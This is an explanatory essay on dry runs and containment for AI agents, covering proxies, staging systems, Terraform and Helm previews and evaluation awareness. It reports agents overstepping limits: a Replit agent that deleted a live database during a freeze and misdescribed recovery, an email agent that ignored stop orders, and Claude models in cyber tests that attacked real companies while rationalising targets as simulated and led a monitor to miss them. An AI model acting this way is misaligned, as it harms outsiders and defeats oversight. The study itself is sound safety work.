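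The approver is a language model, so it can misread a report or judge the same report differently on another day. SABER's scoring also relies partly on a language model and can make the same kinds of mistakes. The developers compared CAPER with only one permission system in commercial use, the one in Anthropic's Claude Code. They left out the automatic reviewer in OpenAI's Codex because by default it reviews only requests that go beyond the agent's workspace.

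### Answering outgoing calls from a recording proxy

With the network off, the account-closing script would fail at its first call to the billing service. A recording proxy, which is a program between the script and the outside world, lets the script continue by recording each outgoing request and returning an invented reply. The employee would get a list of 200 refunds with their amounts, and the billing service would receive nothing. The CAPER paper suggests using such a proxy outside the laboratory, so that each attempted request still appears in the effects report.

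The proxy's invented replies make the dry run less realistic. If the billing service would have refused 12 of the 200 refunds, a proxy that accepts everything hides those refusals. If the script copies a refund number from the reply into the farewell email, the proxy must invent one, and a later step may reject it. Replies recorded from earlier real runs are more realistic, but they exist only for requests that somebody has already made. The dry run's report should therefore mark every invented reply, as CAPER does when a benchmark supplies fixed answers for a network service.

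Some operations, such as downloading a software package, need real replies. *Shall We Approve?* argues that a system can allow connections to package registries, because whatever they return stays in the container and disappears with a rollback. A rollback does remove the reply, but the request can still reveal a secret, for example if a malicious program puts a stolen password in the package's name.

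Cordon, a system for AI agents, uses a proxy that allows and logs real traffic to approved hosts. The owner can use the log to see afterwards which connections the program made, but logging doesn't hold any of them back.

### Staging effects and releasing them later

Staging an effect means recording it and holding it back until someone approves or discards it. A staging system keeps the recorded requests to carry out if approved, whereas a recording proxy discards them when the trial ends. A single run can therefore serve as both the preview and the real operation when effects are staged.

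Cordon stages the effects of an entire task. Chen and colleagues give the example of an agent investigating a system failure. It reads log files that happen to contain a secret key, summarises them, saves a note and prepares a message to colleagues. Each step is reasonable by itself, but together they may send the key to people who shouldn't have it.

Cordon writes the note to a shadow copy of the files and puts the message in an "effect outbox". The outbox records the recipient, the content and the earlier results the agent derived the message from. When the task is ready to commit, Cordon checks all the pending changes and messages together. It can then block the message because of its origin, even if the summary is worded so differently that a search for the key would find nothing.

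Chen and colleagues tested Cordon on 45 workflows that each contained a harmful effect. Without protection, the agent committed the effect in all 45. Defences modelled on existing approaches stopped 14 of the effects and detected 5 others only afterwards. Cordon stopped all 45. The team built the workflows around the kinds of risk that Cordon checks for, so the result confirms that the checks work but doesn't show how many harmful effects Cordon would miss in ordinary use.

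Cordon took a median of 4 milliseconds to discard staged changes, and in all 15 trials the agent's task could then continue from a clean state. The usual restore command of Git, a program that tracks versions of files, left a median of 73 differences behind because it doesn't touch files that Git isn't tracking.

Cordon's effect on speed depends on how people respond to its requests for approval. The average task took 25.6 seconds without Cordon and 31.4 seconds, including the wait for approval, when the reviewer approved everything. When the reviewer rejected risky actions, the average fell to 23.6 seconds because the agent stopped before taking all its steps.

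Atomix, another staging system for AI agents, treats effects according to whether they can be reversed. *Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that books a flight, a hotel and a car and then sends a confirmation email. Because the bookings are reversible, the system makes them at once and cancels them if the task fails. It holds the email, which is irreversible, and tells the agent that the email is queued. It also delays effects that are easy to postpone, such as writing a local file.

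Holding an effect back raises the question of when it is safe to release it, particularly if several agents are working on the same thing. Atomix numbers pieces of work in the order in which they start. Let T be a group of actions that must succeed or fail together, and let e(T) be the highest number among the things T read or changed. Each resource r, such as a customer's order, has a marker called frontier(r). The marker reaches a given number only when all work on r with a lower number has finished. Atomix commits T only if

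frontier(r) ≥ e(T), for every resource r that T read or changed.

Suppose one agent starts to cancel an order as number 5, and another starts to change its delivery address as number 6. The address change has to wait for the cancellation to finish. If the cancellation succeeds, the second agent's information about the order is out of date, so Atomix abandons the address change and the agent has to try again. In 100 test runs with four agents competing over the same order, Atomix allowed no conflicting changes, while agents without such a system made about five per run.

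Mohammadi and colleagues also ran 500 trials in which a task failed or became invalid and its email should not have gone out. Atomix released none of these emails, and it delivered all 500 in a matching set of valid tasks. A system that acted first and tried to cancel afterwards sent 400 of the unwanted emails. Two older mechanisms also held back every unwanted email, but they needed more code for each tool.

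These results depend on correct labels. When the researchers deliberately labeled the email with the wrong class, Atomix released 300 of the 500 unwanted messages. Atomix recovered from faults about as well as a simpler method that restores the agent's last saved state. When each tool call had a 30% chance of failing, Atomix completed 17 of 30 customer-service tasks cleanly, and the simpler method completed 16.

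Staging an action works only if the task can continue without a real reply to it. An agent that negotiates a price can't hold its offer in an outbox, because it needs the other party's answer to decide what to do next.

### Acting first and compensating afterwards

If nobody can contain or postpone an effect, the only option left is to let it happen and then compensate with a second action that cancels the first, such as a refund. In database research, a saga is a series of steps that each have a compensating action. Compensation can help a system recover from failures, but it can't turn an operation into a dry run. If the account-closing script refunds 200 customers and then charges them again, their balances may end up right, but they will still have seen two unexplained entries on their statements.

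Compensation can also fail. *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail* (Trofimov and Novikov, 2026) describes an agent with a travel budget of 1,500 euros that books a flight for 900 and a hotel for 700 at the same time. Both bookings succeed, but together they exceed the budget. The agent cancels the hotel and finds that the flight is non-refundable.

They list eight ways in which the outside world can end up inconsistent with what a task was supposed to do:

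| Anomaly | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Duplicated effect | One intended action happens twice | A payment succeeds but the confirmation gets lost, so the program pays again |
| Missing effect | The task finishes without an action it required | The program assumes that an unconfirmed payment succeeded and completes the order |
| Orphaned compensation | The program cancels an action without knowing whether it happened | The program refunds a payment that never went through |
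| Residue | An abandoned task leaves an effect behind | A cancelled trip leaves a non-refundable ticket |
| Premature effect | An effect gets out before the decision on which it depends | An offer letter goes out, and the manager then refuses approval |
| Contaminated effect | A lasting action depends on something that the program later cancels | Invitations name a room whose booking no longer exists |
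| Conflicting effects | Independent tasks change the same thing in an uncontrolled order | Two coding agents publish incompatible versions of a file |
| Phantom compensation | The program withdraws an effect, but an outsider has already acted on it | A supplier starts work on an offer that the company then withdraws |

The catalogue leaves out planning errors, such as booking a hotel in the wrong city. Trofimov and Novikov don't claim to have proved that it covers everything else.

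Judging by the two systems' stated aims, they find that Atomix addresses more of these anomalies than Cordon does, and that neither can prevent phantom compensation. A dry run built into the tool would help with premature effects, since it would show the effects of an operation before any of them happened. A temporary hold would also help, such as a hotel reservation that expires after an hour unless the customer confirms it.

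### Four limits of black-box tools

A black-box tool is one that a program can call but can't inspect or change. Trofimov and Novikov identify four guarantees that no system built on such tools can give in general. They derive these limits from their definitions and leave formal proofs for later work.

A program cannot always tell whether an operation took effect. Suppose it sends a payment and the connection breaks before a reply arrives. If the program sends the payment again, the customer may pay twice. If it carries on, the payment may be missing, and if it issues a refund, it may return money it never received. If it abandons the task, the customer may have paid for something they will never get, and if it waits, the task never finishes. Only the payment service can resolve this, for example by letting the program look up the payment's status or by recognising a repeated request and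 returning the original result.

**Conflicts between irreversible effects.** Suppose two agents email the same group about a meeting, one giving the time as three o'clock and the other as four, and the recipients believe whichever email arrives last. If the emails arrive in the wrong order, no general procedure can withdraw both and resend them in the right order. A correction email might help, but that remedy is specific to meetings and emails. A general solution has to prevent the conflict by routing all messages to the group through a component that controls their order.

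Compensation can reverse a company's own action, but not what others did in response. Suppose a company sends an order to a supplier, who buys steel to fulfil it. If the company then cancels, the supplier still has the steel, even if the cancellation is valid. The only general protection is to withhold the order from the supplier until it is final.

A staging system can hold several irreversible effects until all of them are ready, but it still has to release them one after the other. Suppose a task has to email a signed contract and transfer a deposit through a bank. If the email goes out and the bank then rejects the transfer, the company has sent a contract without a deposit and can't recall the email. The release would be all or nothing only if both services could first guarantee that they can act and then wait for a final instruction, which ordinary email servers and most web services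 can't do. Atomix has the same limitation. It retries the failed action a limited number of times, then stops and records which effects were released and which were not.

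## How well does a dry run predict the real run?

Suppose the billing service now has a dry run, and the employee previews the account-closing script on Friday. The preview correctly lists 200 dormant accounts, and a manager approves it. Over the weekend, one of those customers logs in and places an order. When the script runs on Monday, it closes that customer's account too.

### The world changes after the preview

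The usual precaution is a version check. The database gives each record a version number that goes up with every change. The dry run saves the number, and the real run changes the record only if the number hasn't changed. The weekend order would have raised the version, so the script would have skipped that account. It would also have skipped a customer's account if she had only changed her newsletter settings.

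*Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (Zheng, Long and colleagues, 2026) measured how often such checks stop actions that are still safe. Its test, ShiftGuard, covers 16 operations, such as restarting a failed job or deleting an unused file. In most trials, something changes after a program reads a record and before it writes to it. ShiftGuard pairs harmful changes with harmless ones. For example, when a program is about to put a validated copy of some data into use, the harmful change marks the validation as failed, and the harmless one updates an audit entry. Both raise the record's version from 17 to 18. A third kind of change adds a note elsewhere and leaves the version at 17.

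They compared three checks, each of which the database made in the same step as the write:

| The write goes ahead unless | Harmful writes (of 3,520 trials) | Safe writes refused (of 1,600 trials with a harmless change) |
|---|---|---|
| (no check) | 45.5% | 0% |
| anything in the system has changed | 0% | 100% |
| this record has changed | 0% | 80% |
| the conditions that make the write safe no longer hold | 0% | 0% |

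The researchers chose the mixture of changes, so the 80% doesn't predict how often a version check would refuse safe work elsewhere. The condition check also had an advantage because its conditions covered every harmful change in these trials. When the researchers added five hazards that the conditions didn't cover, the check stopped none of them.

The version check stopped three of the five. The other two got past all three checks because they changed something outside the record. In one, a new job starts to rely on a file just before the program deletes it. Making the deletion conditional on a search for such jobs helped if the job was already on record, but if the two operations overlapped, the deletion still went through in all 100 trials. Only a shared lock, which made one operation wait for the other, prevented the deletion.

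An ordinary dry run is most like another arrangement in the study, in which the program checks the conditions and then writes in a separate step. This arrangement did no better than having no check when the researchers deliberately made a change between the two steps. When changes came at random moments, at most 0.2% of attempts did harm, presumably because the gap between the steps was so short. The gap is far longer when a preview waits all weekend for approval, so the real run has to check the conditions again.

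If an AI agent is involved, the surrounding software should keep the version number itself. When the check relied on the number a language model had written into its proposal, 4.9% of decisions led to harmful writes. If the model writes 18 instead of 17, and a harmful change has just raised the version to 18, the check passes. Phi-4-mini, a small model, got the number wrong in 43.7% of its proposals.

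An agent may also retry after a refusal. In cases where no retry was safe, agents retried 48.2% of the time when they learned only that the version had changed and saw a possibly outdated copy of the record. They retried 1.6% of the time when the refusal notice included the failed condition and its current value.

### Saved plans

Terraform sets up servers and networks from a written description. Its `terraform plan` command compares the description with what exists and lists the changes needed. By default this list is only a forecast, and HashiCorp's *terraform plan command* warns that other changes made before the real run may alter the final effect. If the user saves the plan to a file, `terraform apply` can carry out those exact changes later, according to HashiCorp's *Terraform workflow for provisioning infrastructure*.

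A saved plan fixes what Terraform will attempt, but the infrastructure can change before Terraform applies the plan. Terraform therefore refuses plans that it classifies as stale. According to the answer to kansberry in *Question on "Error: Saved plan is stale"*, Terraform keeps a record of everything it manages and gives each new version of this record a serial number. The plan file contains the serial number of the version on which Terraform based the plan, and the plan is stale if that number does not match the latest one.

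Because one serial number covers the whole record, a change to one server can make a plan for another server stale. According to a reply in the forum thread *Showing what has changed on stale plan*, a plan can become stale even when someone has edited only the record. The check can also miss real changes. If a colleague resizes a server on the cloud provider's website, Terraform's record stays the same, so the serial number still matches.

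A plan can also fail to predict the real run if a file it read changes afterwards. In a GitHub bug report, *Terraform reports an "inconsistent final plan" if a templatefile changes*, a user describes removing one machine from a group. The removal altered a file that Terraform had read while planning, and `terraform apply` stopped with an error.

### Later steps need what earlier steps create

If a script creates a folder and then copies a report into it, the folder won't exist when a dry run reaches the second step. Reporting the missing folder as an error would be a false alarm, because the real run would have created it. But if the dry run skips the copy, it may miss a real problem, such as a disk without enough space for the report.

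Running the script in a container solves this, because the first step really happens there and the second step finds the folder. Terraform can't do the same with a rented server, because the preview must not create one. In Cloud Posse's example, Terraform has to create a server and then add it to a load balancer, which distributes traffic among several servers. The load balancer needs the server's address, which doesn't exist until the server does, so the plan shows the placeholder "(known after apply)" instead.

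This plan shows that the load balancer will get another server, but the reader can't check whether the firewall will allow traffic to that server's address. Terraform can't check the address yet either. HashiCorp's *Terraform data concepts* advises the programmers who connect Terraform to cloud services not to raise errors about unknown values, because Terraform will validate the values again once they are known. If the address is then unacceptable, the error appears during the real run, after the server has been created and has started to incur charges.

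Placeholders can also make a plan list changes that the real run doesn't make. HashiCorp's *Inaccurate modifications in the Terraform plan* shows a plan with two changes, followed by a run that made only one. The second item took its text from a data source that the configuration explicitly marked as dependent on the first item. Because the first item was about to change, Terraform couldn't determine in advance whether the text would change too, so it listed an update in case it did. The text turned out to be the same. HashiCorp recommends removing such explicit dependencies where possible, so that Terraform can infer the real ones.

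### The dry run stops before the check that fails

Helm is a program that installs packaged applications on Kubernetes. In November 2025, a user reported that its dry run had passed a faulty description (Helm, 2025, issue 31505). The description put a program's memory limit one level too high in the hierarchy, where Kubernetes has no such field. Helm 4.0.0 found no errors in a dry run with the options `--dry-run=server` and `--server-side=true`, but the real installation failed with the message "field not declared in schema". When the user tried a server-side dry run of the same description with kubectl, it returned the error immediately.

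Both programs offer a "server" dry run, but kubectl's stops only at storage, whereas Helm's must have stopped before the check that rejected the real installation. The user had no reason to expect this, since Helm's design document, *Utilize Server Side Apply for installs/upgrades*, recommends `--dry-run=server` for an accurate simulation. The report is labeled "feature", which may mean that the maintainers see the deeper check as a feature they haven't built yet.

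"No errors" therefore meant only that Helm had found none before it stopped, and the output didn't show where it had stopped. A user can find out how far a dry run goes by giving it descriptions with known mistakes, such as a misplaced field or a name already in use, and noting which mistakes it catches.

### Values that exist only after the commit

The database assigns some values at or shortly before the commit point. Besides the random identifiers mentioned earlier, Kubernetes gives each object a version that tracks what is in storage, which a new object doesn't have until it is saved. Creation times also differ between a dry run and the real run, but the designers chose to fill them in during a dry run because they saw fewer ways to misuse them.

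A simple remedy for a random identifier is to let the caller choose it and use the same one in the dry run and the real run. A clash with somebody else's choice is extremely unlikely.

Invoice numbers are harder because they have to be consecutive. A dry run may report that the next invoice will be number 1043, but another sale can take that number first. The system could make the prediction exact by reserving 1043 for the real run, but the reservation is a side effect, and it leaves a gap in the numbers if the real run never happens.

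### AI models may notice that the run isn't live

An ordinary program does the same thing in a test as in real use unless someone has written it to do otherwise, but a language model may pick up on signs of a test without anyone having intended it. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models to tell records of tests from records of real use, including both conversations and agent tasks. The score is the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen test record as more test-like than a randomly chosen real one, so guessing would give 0.5. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. The newest models tested from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI each did better than their predecessors.

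This measures what models can do when asked. It doesn't show that they would wonder about it unprompted or act on their suspicion. Writing style also affected the scores. Every model rated records written by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 as the most like real use.

A model's answers may not reveal that it can distinguish tests from real use. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, examined six open models, whose internals researchers can inspect. All six had an internal signal that separated test prompts from real ones to some degree, but at least 93.9% of each model's answers to test questions gave no sign of this awareness. Searching an agent's written reasoning for remarks such as "this is a test" could therefore miss many cases.

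Some commercial models make such remarks often. Heidari and colleagues mention an outside evaluator that declined to assess a leading model's alignment for this reason. Anthropic found significantly more of these remarks from Claude Sonnet 5 than from its earlier models, and Transformer reports a similar increase from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026. OpenAI says that in a simulation of more than 54,000 of its own coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as Sol. Astra may behave better, or it may be better at recognising a test. OpenAI lists evaluation awareness among the limitations of its alignment results.

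The evidence that models behave differently when they recognise a test is more mixed. Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation Faking*, observed that a model occasionally recognised a standard safety test without any hints and then behaved differently. *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) cites experiments in which models took more covert actions once researchers removed the models' reasoning about being tested. But Abdelnabi and Salem, in *Do LLMs Comply Differently During Tests?*, note that models may comply more readily with harmful requests when there seem to be no real consequences. A dry run could therefore make an agent look either safer or more reckless than it is.

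Anthropic suppressed the internal signal in Claude Opus 4.6 and found modest increases in some misbehaviour, such as cooperation with harmful instructions, but little effect on other tests. The system card, quoted by thezvi in *Claude Opus 4.6*, gives two possible explanations. The model may be more willing to assist misuse in real use than in tests, or suspecting a test may be part of how it recognises misuse, in which case it would also suspect a test when it met misuse in real use. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) reports that changing the signal at a single layer of three open models had almost no effect on their behaviour, although its main experiments changed several layers at once. The evidence that models can recognise tests is much stronger than the evidence about how this changes their behaviour.

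How well a dry run predicts the real run depends largely on whether the agent suspects a test more often than it would in real use. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) points out that if the tasks are the same in both, they will arouse about the same suspicion, and the test remains representative. Signs in the environment, such as an invented reply from a billing service, are a bigger problem because they occur only in the dry run.

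More realistic tests seem to help by making it harder for a model to tell that it is being tested. According to OpenAI figures reported by Digital Today, GPT-5.2 recognised tests 99.72% of the time under the usual method, but only 5.12% of the time under a newer method called Deployment Simulation. That is close to the 5.38% of real inputs that it mistook for tests. Li and colleagues examined a related technique, which removes the last messages from a real conversation and has the new model write replacements. Even with nine messages replaced, the style of the model that wrote the earlier messages still affected the ratings.

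### Replies that depend on the effect

Suppose an AI agent is buying a used van for a company and plans to offer 9,000 euros. If the seller accepts, the agent will arrange payment. If the seller asks for more, the agent will consult the manager, and if the van is already sold, it will look for another. The manager wants a dry run that shows how the purchase will turn out.

If the dry run sends the offer, the seller receives it, which is a side effect. If the dry run withholds the offer, the seller has nothing to answer, so the dry run can't show what the agent would do next.

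This follows from noninterference, under which the seller must see the same things whether or not the dry run takes place. He can react only to what he sees, so he must also act the same way in both cases, and the agent can't learn from his actions how he would have answered the offer. In general, if a later step depends on how an outside party reacts to an earlier effect, a run that withholds the effect can't show that step.

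The dry run could simulate the seller. This works well if the outside party is a program and the company has a copy of it with the same data, because the copy can run inside the effect boundary and give the real answer. A human seller's answer depends on things only he knows, such as the lowest price he would accept, so a simulated answer is only a guess. The dry run can still show the offer and what the agent would do after each likely reply, and that may be enough for the manager to approve it.

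A read-only quote gets some real information from the seller without committing the company to anything, because the agent asks for the price but makes no offer. However, the seller learns that someone is interested, and his asking price doesn't reveal whether he would take 9,000. Quotes work better when a seller publishes them automatically, as a parcel service does with an online price calculator, because a single enquiry is then unlikely to affect the price. Even so, the price may change before the real run.

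With an expiring hold, the seller agrees to keep the van for the company at 9,300 euros until Friday noon. The agent can now preview the payment and the transport on real terms, and the preview won't go out of date before the deadline because nobody else can buy the van. If the manager says no, the hold ends by itself. The hold is still a side effect, since another buyer who calls on Thursday will hear that the van isn't available. The company also won't find out whether the seller would have accepted 9,000 euros.

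## Does telling an AI agent that nothing is real make a run harmless?

The manager who wants a dry run of the van purchase could add "Don't send anything to the seller" or "The seller is simulated, so nothing here is real" to the agent's prompt. With either sentence, the agent still has its email account and could still email the seller.

The first sentence is an instruction, and if the agent follows it, no offer goes out. The second is a claim, and it protects the seller only if it is true. If it is false and the agent believes it, the agent has no reason to hold back, and a real person receives an offer of 9,000 euros.

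Neither sentence is a control. A language model chooses each action based on its context, which is all the text available to it, including the prompt, the conversation so far and the results of earlier tool calls. A sentence in the prompt is one of many influences on that choice, and it has no effect on the software that carries out the tool calls. If the model makes a call to send an email, the email goes out. A run that relies on such a sentence is an asserted dry run.

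### Two instructions that failed

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs, was building an application on Replit, a service whose AI agent writes and runs code on request. He had declared a freeze on code changes and, according to SFist (2025), had told the agent to "always show all proposed changes before implementing". Tom's Hardware reports that on the ninth day he discovered the agent had deleted a live database.

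The evidence comes mainly from Lemkin's own posts and screenshots, and The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database, faked data* (2025) presents the deletion as his claim. The agent's account of the deletion was unreliable. It wrote that it had "panicked", which doesn't explain why it deleted the data, and that recovery was impossible. But Replit's documentation described a rollback that covers database changes, as The Stack pointed out, and Replit did recover the data, according to *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos*. The freeze was only an instruction to an agent that could still write to the live database.

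The second case involves OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent that can manage email. Summer Yue, the director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, asked it to suggest which emails to archive or delete, and added "don't action until I tell you to". TechBriefly (2026) reports that the agent did well for weeks on a small test inbox. When she connected it to her main inbox in February 2026, it deleted more than 200 emails. She told it from her phone to stop, but it carried on until she ran to her computer and killed its processes.

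Yue attributes the deletions to context compaction, according to Particle.news' *Meta AI Safety Director Says OpenClaw Agent Deleted Hundreds of Emails*. When a model's limited context fills up, the agent's software replaces older text with a shorter version. Her main inbox was large enough to fill the context, and the shortened version no longer contained the instruction to wait. If this is right, the weeks of testing could not have revealed the problem, because the test inbox was presumably too small to trigger compaction.

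Tom's Hardware reports that the agent afterwards offered to save her request as a permanent rule. That might protect the rule from compaction, but the model might still not follow it. It would be safer to give the agent a password or key that lets it read emails but not delete them. The agent could still list its suggestions, and if it lost the instruction and tried to delete emails, the mail service would block the deletion.

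### Planning modes

Many coding agents have a planning mode, in which the agent studies a project and proposes changes before making any. The plan serves the same purpose as a dry run's report. A developer can build this mode by leaving the agent's tools in place and telling it only to plan, or by removing the tools that make changes.

OpenDev, an open-source coding agent, uses the second method. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (Bui, 2026) describes a Normal Mode with full access to tools and a Plan Mode with read-only tools. The software sends the model a description of each tool it can call, and OpenDev can restrict an agent to a list of allowed tools by leaving out the descriptions of all others. If the planner stops following its instructions to plan, it still has no editing tool to call.

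OpenDev also uses instructions, but they are only the first of five layers of protection. The second is the restriction on tools. The others are an approval system for actions, checks on individual tool calls, and scripts that let the user block a call before it runs. Because instructions lose their influence in long sessions, OpenDev repeats some of them when the model has to make a relevant decision.

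A model might guess the name of a common tool and call it even if the tool was left out of the descriptions, so the software that receives the call should also check the list of allowed tools. The restriction can also fail if a tool is wrongly classified as read-only. A command line can still make changes even if the planner is supposed to use it only for reading, and a tool that fetches web pages can reveal information to whoever runs the website.

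Like other dry runs that stop early, a read-only planner loses some fidelity, because it can read a migration script but can't run it to see what it does.

Soldani (2026), in *Claude Code Complete User Handbook*, draws the same distinction for Anthropic's coding agent. He separates instructions, which are advisory, from permission rules, sandboxing and operating-system isolation, which are enforced. He writes that a company that puts its standards in the agent's instruction file has "documented an intention". He considers confusing the advisory and enforced layers the most common cause of loss of control.

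### The evaluations run with Irregular

The most detailed evidence about the other sentence, "nothing here is real", comes from tests that went wrong. Before Anthropic releases a model, it tests how well the model can attack computer systems, and it runs some of these tests with an outside company, Irregular. In a capture-the-flag exercise, the model receives a fictional scenario and has to break into another machine to find a hidden piece of text, the "flag". Because the purpose is to find out what the models can do, they run without the filters that block cyberattacks in Anthropic's public products.

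According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the prompts described the environment as a simulation without internet access and set no limits on where the model could look for the flag. But because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the machines had internet access without either company knowing.

On July 21, 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. Two days later, Anthropic began reviewing its own records and stopped all its cyber evaluations. By the next day it had identified three incidents among 141,006 runs in which a model could have reached the internet. The incidents involved six runs, or about one in 23,500, and in four of those runs the model attacked the same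 company.

Anthropic notified Irregular and the three affected organisations on July 27. The two organisations that it managed to reach had not noticed the intrusions.

The review had missed an incident. It used an AI agent to search for the relevant transcripts, the written records of what each model did, and the agent overlooked a set of runs that also had internet access. Anthropic came across these runs in August while collecting transcripts for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems. One run contained a fourth incident, from January 2026. Anthropic disclosed it on September 9 in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), eight months after the first known attack.

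Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including many from training and from tests unrelated to cybersecurity. A first scan flagged 9.2 million transcripts with signs of internet access, such as public web addresses. Claude reviewed these and found the same four incidents, but no others of similar or worse severity. This is somewhat reassuring, although the review depended on a Claude model to recognise misconduct by other Claude models.

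Most of what is known about these runs so far comes from Anthropic itself. According to The Straits Times (*Anthropic reports fourth cybersecurity incident with early version of Claude*), the company has engaged METR to investigate independently, initially for eight weeks.

### What the models concluded

Four models were involved, and each met signs that its targets were real:

| Model | What it did | What it concluded about its targets | How the run ended |
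|---|---|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Took control of an outsider's machine and read one person's personal information | They belonged to the exercise | It reached its length limit |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Copied user data from a company and deleted a user's account | The company was real but part of the exercise | The company's system stopped responding |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package, which 15 outside systems installed, and entered a security company's database | They were simulated | The session timed out |
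| Internal research model | Broke into an unrelated company's system | They were simulated, until it recognised a real company | The model stopped |

The row for Opus 4.7 describes the most aggressive of its four runs. Only the internal research model ended its attack because it realised the target was real.

In all four runs, Opus 4.7 acknowledged in its written reasoning that the company was real, but still assumed that the exercise included it. The company's name was almost the same as the fictional target's. Anthropic later interrupted copies of the run with questions. The model said 89% of the time that the company was real and 75% of the time that it had permission to access the system. When asked who had given that permission, it always conceded that it had none.

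Anthropic also replayed parts of the runs with altered evidence. Opus 4.7 acted against the company in 69% of unaltered replays, and in 67% of those with an added record showing that the business had existed for years. The rate fell to 23% when a notice on the company's system forbade access, and to zero when a message from the operator did. The model's behaviour therefore depended on evidence about whether it had permission, and hardly at all on evidence that the target was real.

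Mythos 5 came close to the right conclusion early on, when it wrote that publishing the package on the real internet would be an attack and "NOT okay". It then decided that it was in a simulation, partly because the year on the computers was 2026. It interpreted later evidence the same way, taking the security scanners that installed its package for scripted characters in the exercise.

Anthropic tested whether the evidence was too weak to recognise by showing separate copies of Mythos 5 the same results one at a time, without the rest of the transcript. The copies judged 79% of the results to come from real systems, whereas the model had clearly labelled about 1% as signs of the real internet during the run. The difference seems to come from the context, which included the model's own earlier decisions as well as the prompt.

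More worryingly, changing the model's stated view often did not change what it did. When the model was about to commit to publishing the package, adding signs of a real system made it acknowledge that the target might be real in about 88% of replays, up from about 11%. It went ahead in about 45% of replays either way. But when Anthropic inserted a line stating outright that the machine was on the public internet, the model never continued by its original route. In 22% of those replays, it looked for a simulated place to publish the package instead.

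Reminders about the limits of the task became less effective within a few turns. Mythos 5 stopped in 90% of replays when the reminder was the last thing in the context, but in only 40% when the model had taken three more turns since the reminder. The reminder was still in the context, whereas in the OpenClaw case the instruction had apparently disappeared.

The internal research model did the most thorough investigation of whether its environment was real. After its assigned target shut down, it ran a series of tests and concluded that it had reached a complete replica of the internet. Much later, it recognised the name of a real company and stopped. This may have been luck, because when Anthropic replayed the run from that point, the model stopped within ten actions only 5.5% of the time.

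The agent was much more likely to stop when it had a way to do so. Anthropic added instructions allowing it to end the task with a command, without penalty, if the environment had failed. With these instructions, it gave up within four turns in every replay from the point where it found its target gone.

The early version of Opus 4.6 accidentally made its target unreachable, then tried to abandon the task with a command that didn't work because of another configuration error. It tried eight times in all, according to SC Media's *Anthropic finds 4th real-world attack by Claude agent, details models' 'biased reasoning'*, while looking for other ways to finish. It never described its surroundings as simulated, but in 87% of its reasoning passages it treated the machines it attacked as part of the exercise.

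Anthropic changed its interpretation of the incidents between its two reports. In July it considered them closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models, which had apparently believed their targets were simulated. In September it wrote that it should not have based such strong claims on what the models had written about their beliefs. It now attributes the behaviour to recklessness in pursuing a task and to biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue.

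### Is a false assurance worse than none?

An agent that doesn't know whether its surroundings are real has a reason to be careful. Telling it they are simulated removes that reason, so a false assurance could be worse than saying nothing.

Even without an experiment, we can conclude that telling a model "you have no internet access" does not make outsiders safer. If the network is closed, the sentence is true, but the closed network already protects them. If the network is open, the sentence is false, and a model that relies on it will misread whatever it finds there. Testers may have other reasons to include the sentence, such as keeping the model from wasting time looking for a connection or refusing an exercise because the target might be real. Those reasons concern the quality of the test.

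Even a false assurance could occasionally prevent harm, because a model that believes it has no internet access is less likely to look for it. The four incidents can't show how often this happened, because they include only runs in which a model found the connection. Nobody would notice a run in which the assurance had discouraged a model from looking.

The best evidence for the stronger claim comes from the internal research model, whose behavior clearly depended on what it took to be true. Anthropic replayed the run from the point where the model had originally stopped, inserting a sentence into its reasoning. The model stopped in every replay with a statement that the environment was real, in 14% with a neutral sentence, and in none with a statement that the environment was simulated.

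But most of that difference came from the true warning. The false assurance lowered the figure only from 14% to zero, the lowest it could go. The experiment also inserted the sentence into the model's own reasoning, late in a run that already contained attacks. It therefore supports telling a model plainly when a target is real, but it doesn't show what would have happened if the original prompt had left out the assurance.

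None of the experiments in Anthropic's assessment tests this directly. Leaving out the sentence that says nothing is real might not have made the models much more cautious, because they may assume they are in a simulation without being told. Anthropic notes that many of its training environments are simulated, which may make its models more likely to assume this when they are unsure.

Other incidents show that a model can do harm even when nobody has falsely told it that it is offline. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access in its own test, and that the model still took unauthorised actions on the live internet. OpenAI's models exploited a previously unknown flaw to get out of their isolated environment, so even an accurate statement that a model is isolated can become false during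 the run.

The missing limits on the task are another possible cause. All four of Anthropic's prompts contained the false assurance, and none specified which systems the model was allowed to attack, so the transcripts aren't enough to separate the effects of the two. The replays with Opus 4.7 suggest the missing limits mattered more for that model. Anthropic thinks a clear statement of what was in and out of scope would probably have kept the models off the internet.

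An experiment could compare four prompts, with and without the assurance and with and without limits on the task. But nobody could responsibly run it on the open internet, and in a closed environment the assurance would be true. Anthropic had the same problem when it built simulated exercises modelled on the incidents. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so in 31% and 33% of runs, and only after stating that the environment was simulated. They were right, so the results are weak evidence of what they would do if they mistook a real environment for a simulated one.

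An agent's mistaken belief can also spread to whatever is checking it. Anthropic tested whether one of its monitors, a language model that reviews transcripts after a run, would have caught Mythos 5. The monitor flagged about 1% of the model's actions, because it accepted the model's repeated statements that everything was simulated. When Anthropic removed the model's reasoning and left the messages, tool calls and results, the monitor flagged about 50%. A monitor for a dry run should use the network's records, rather than the agent's description, to determine where an action went.

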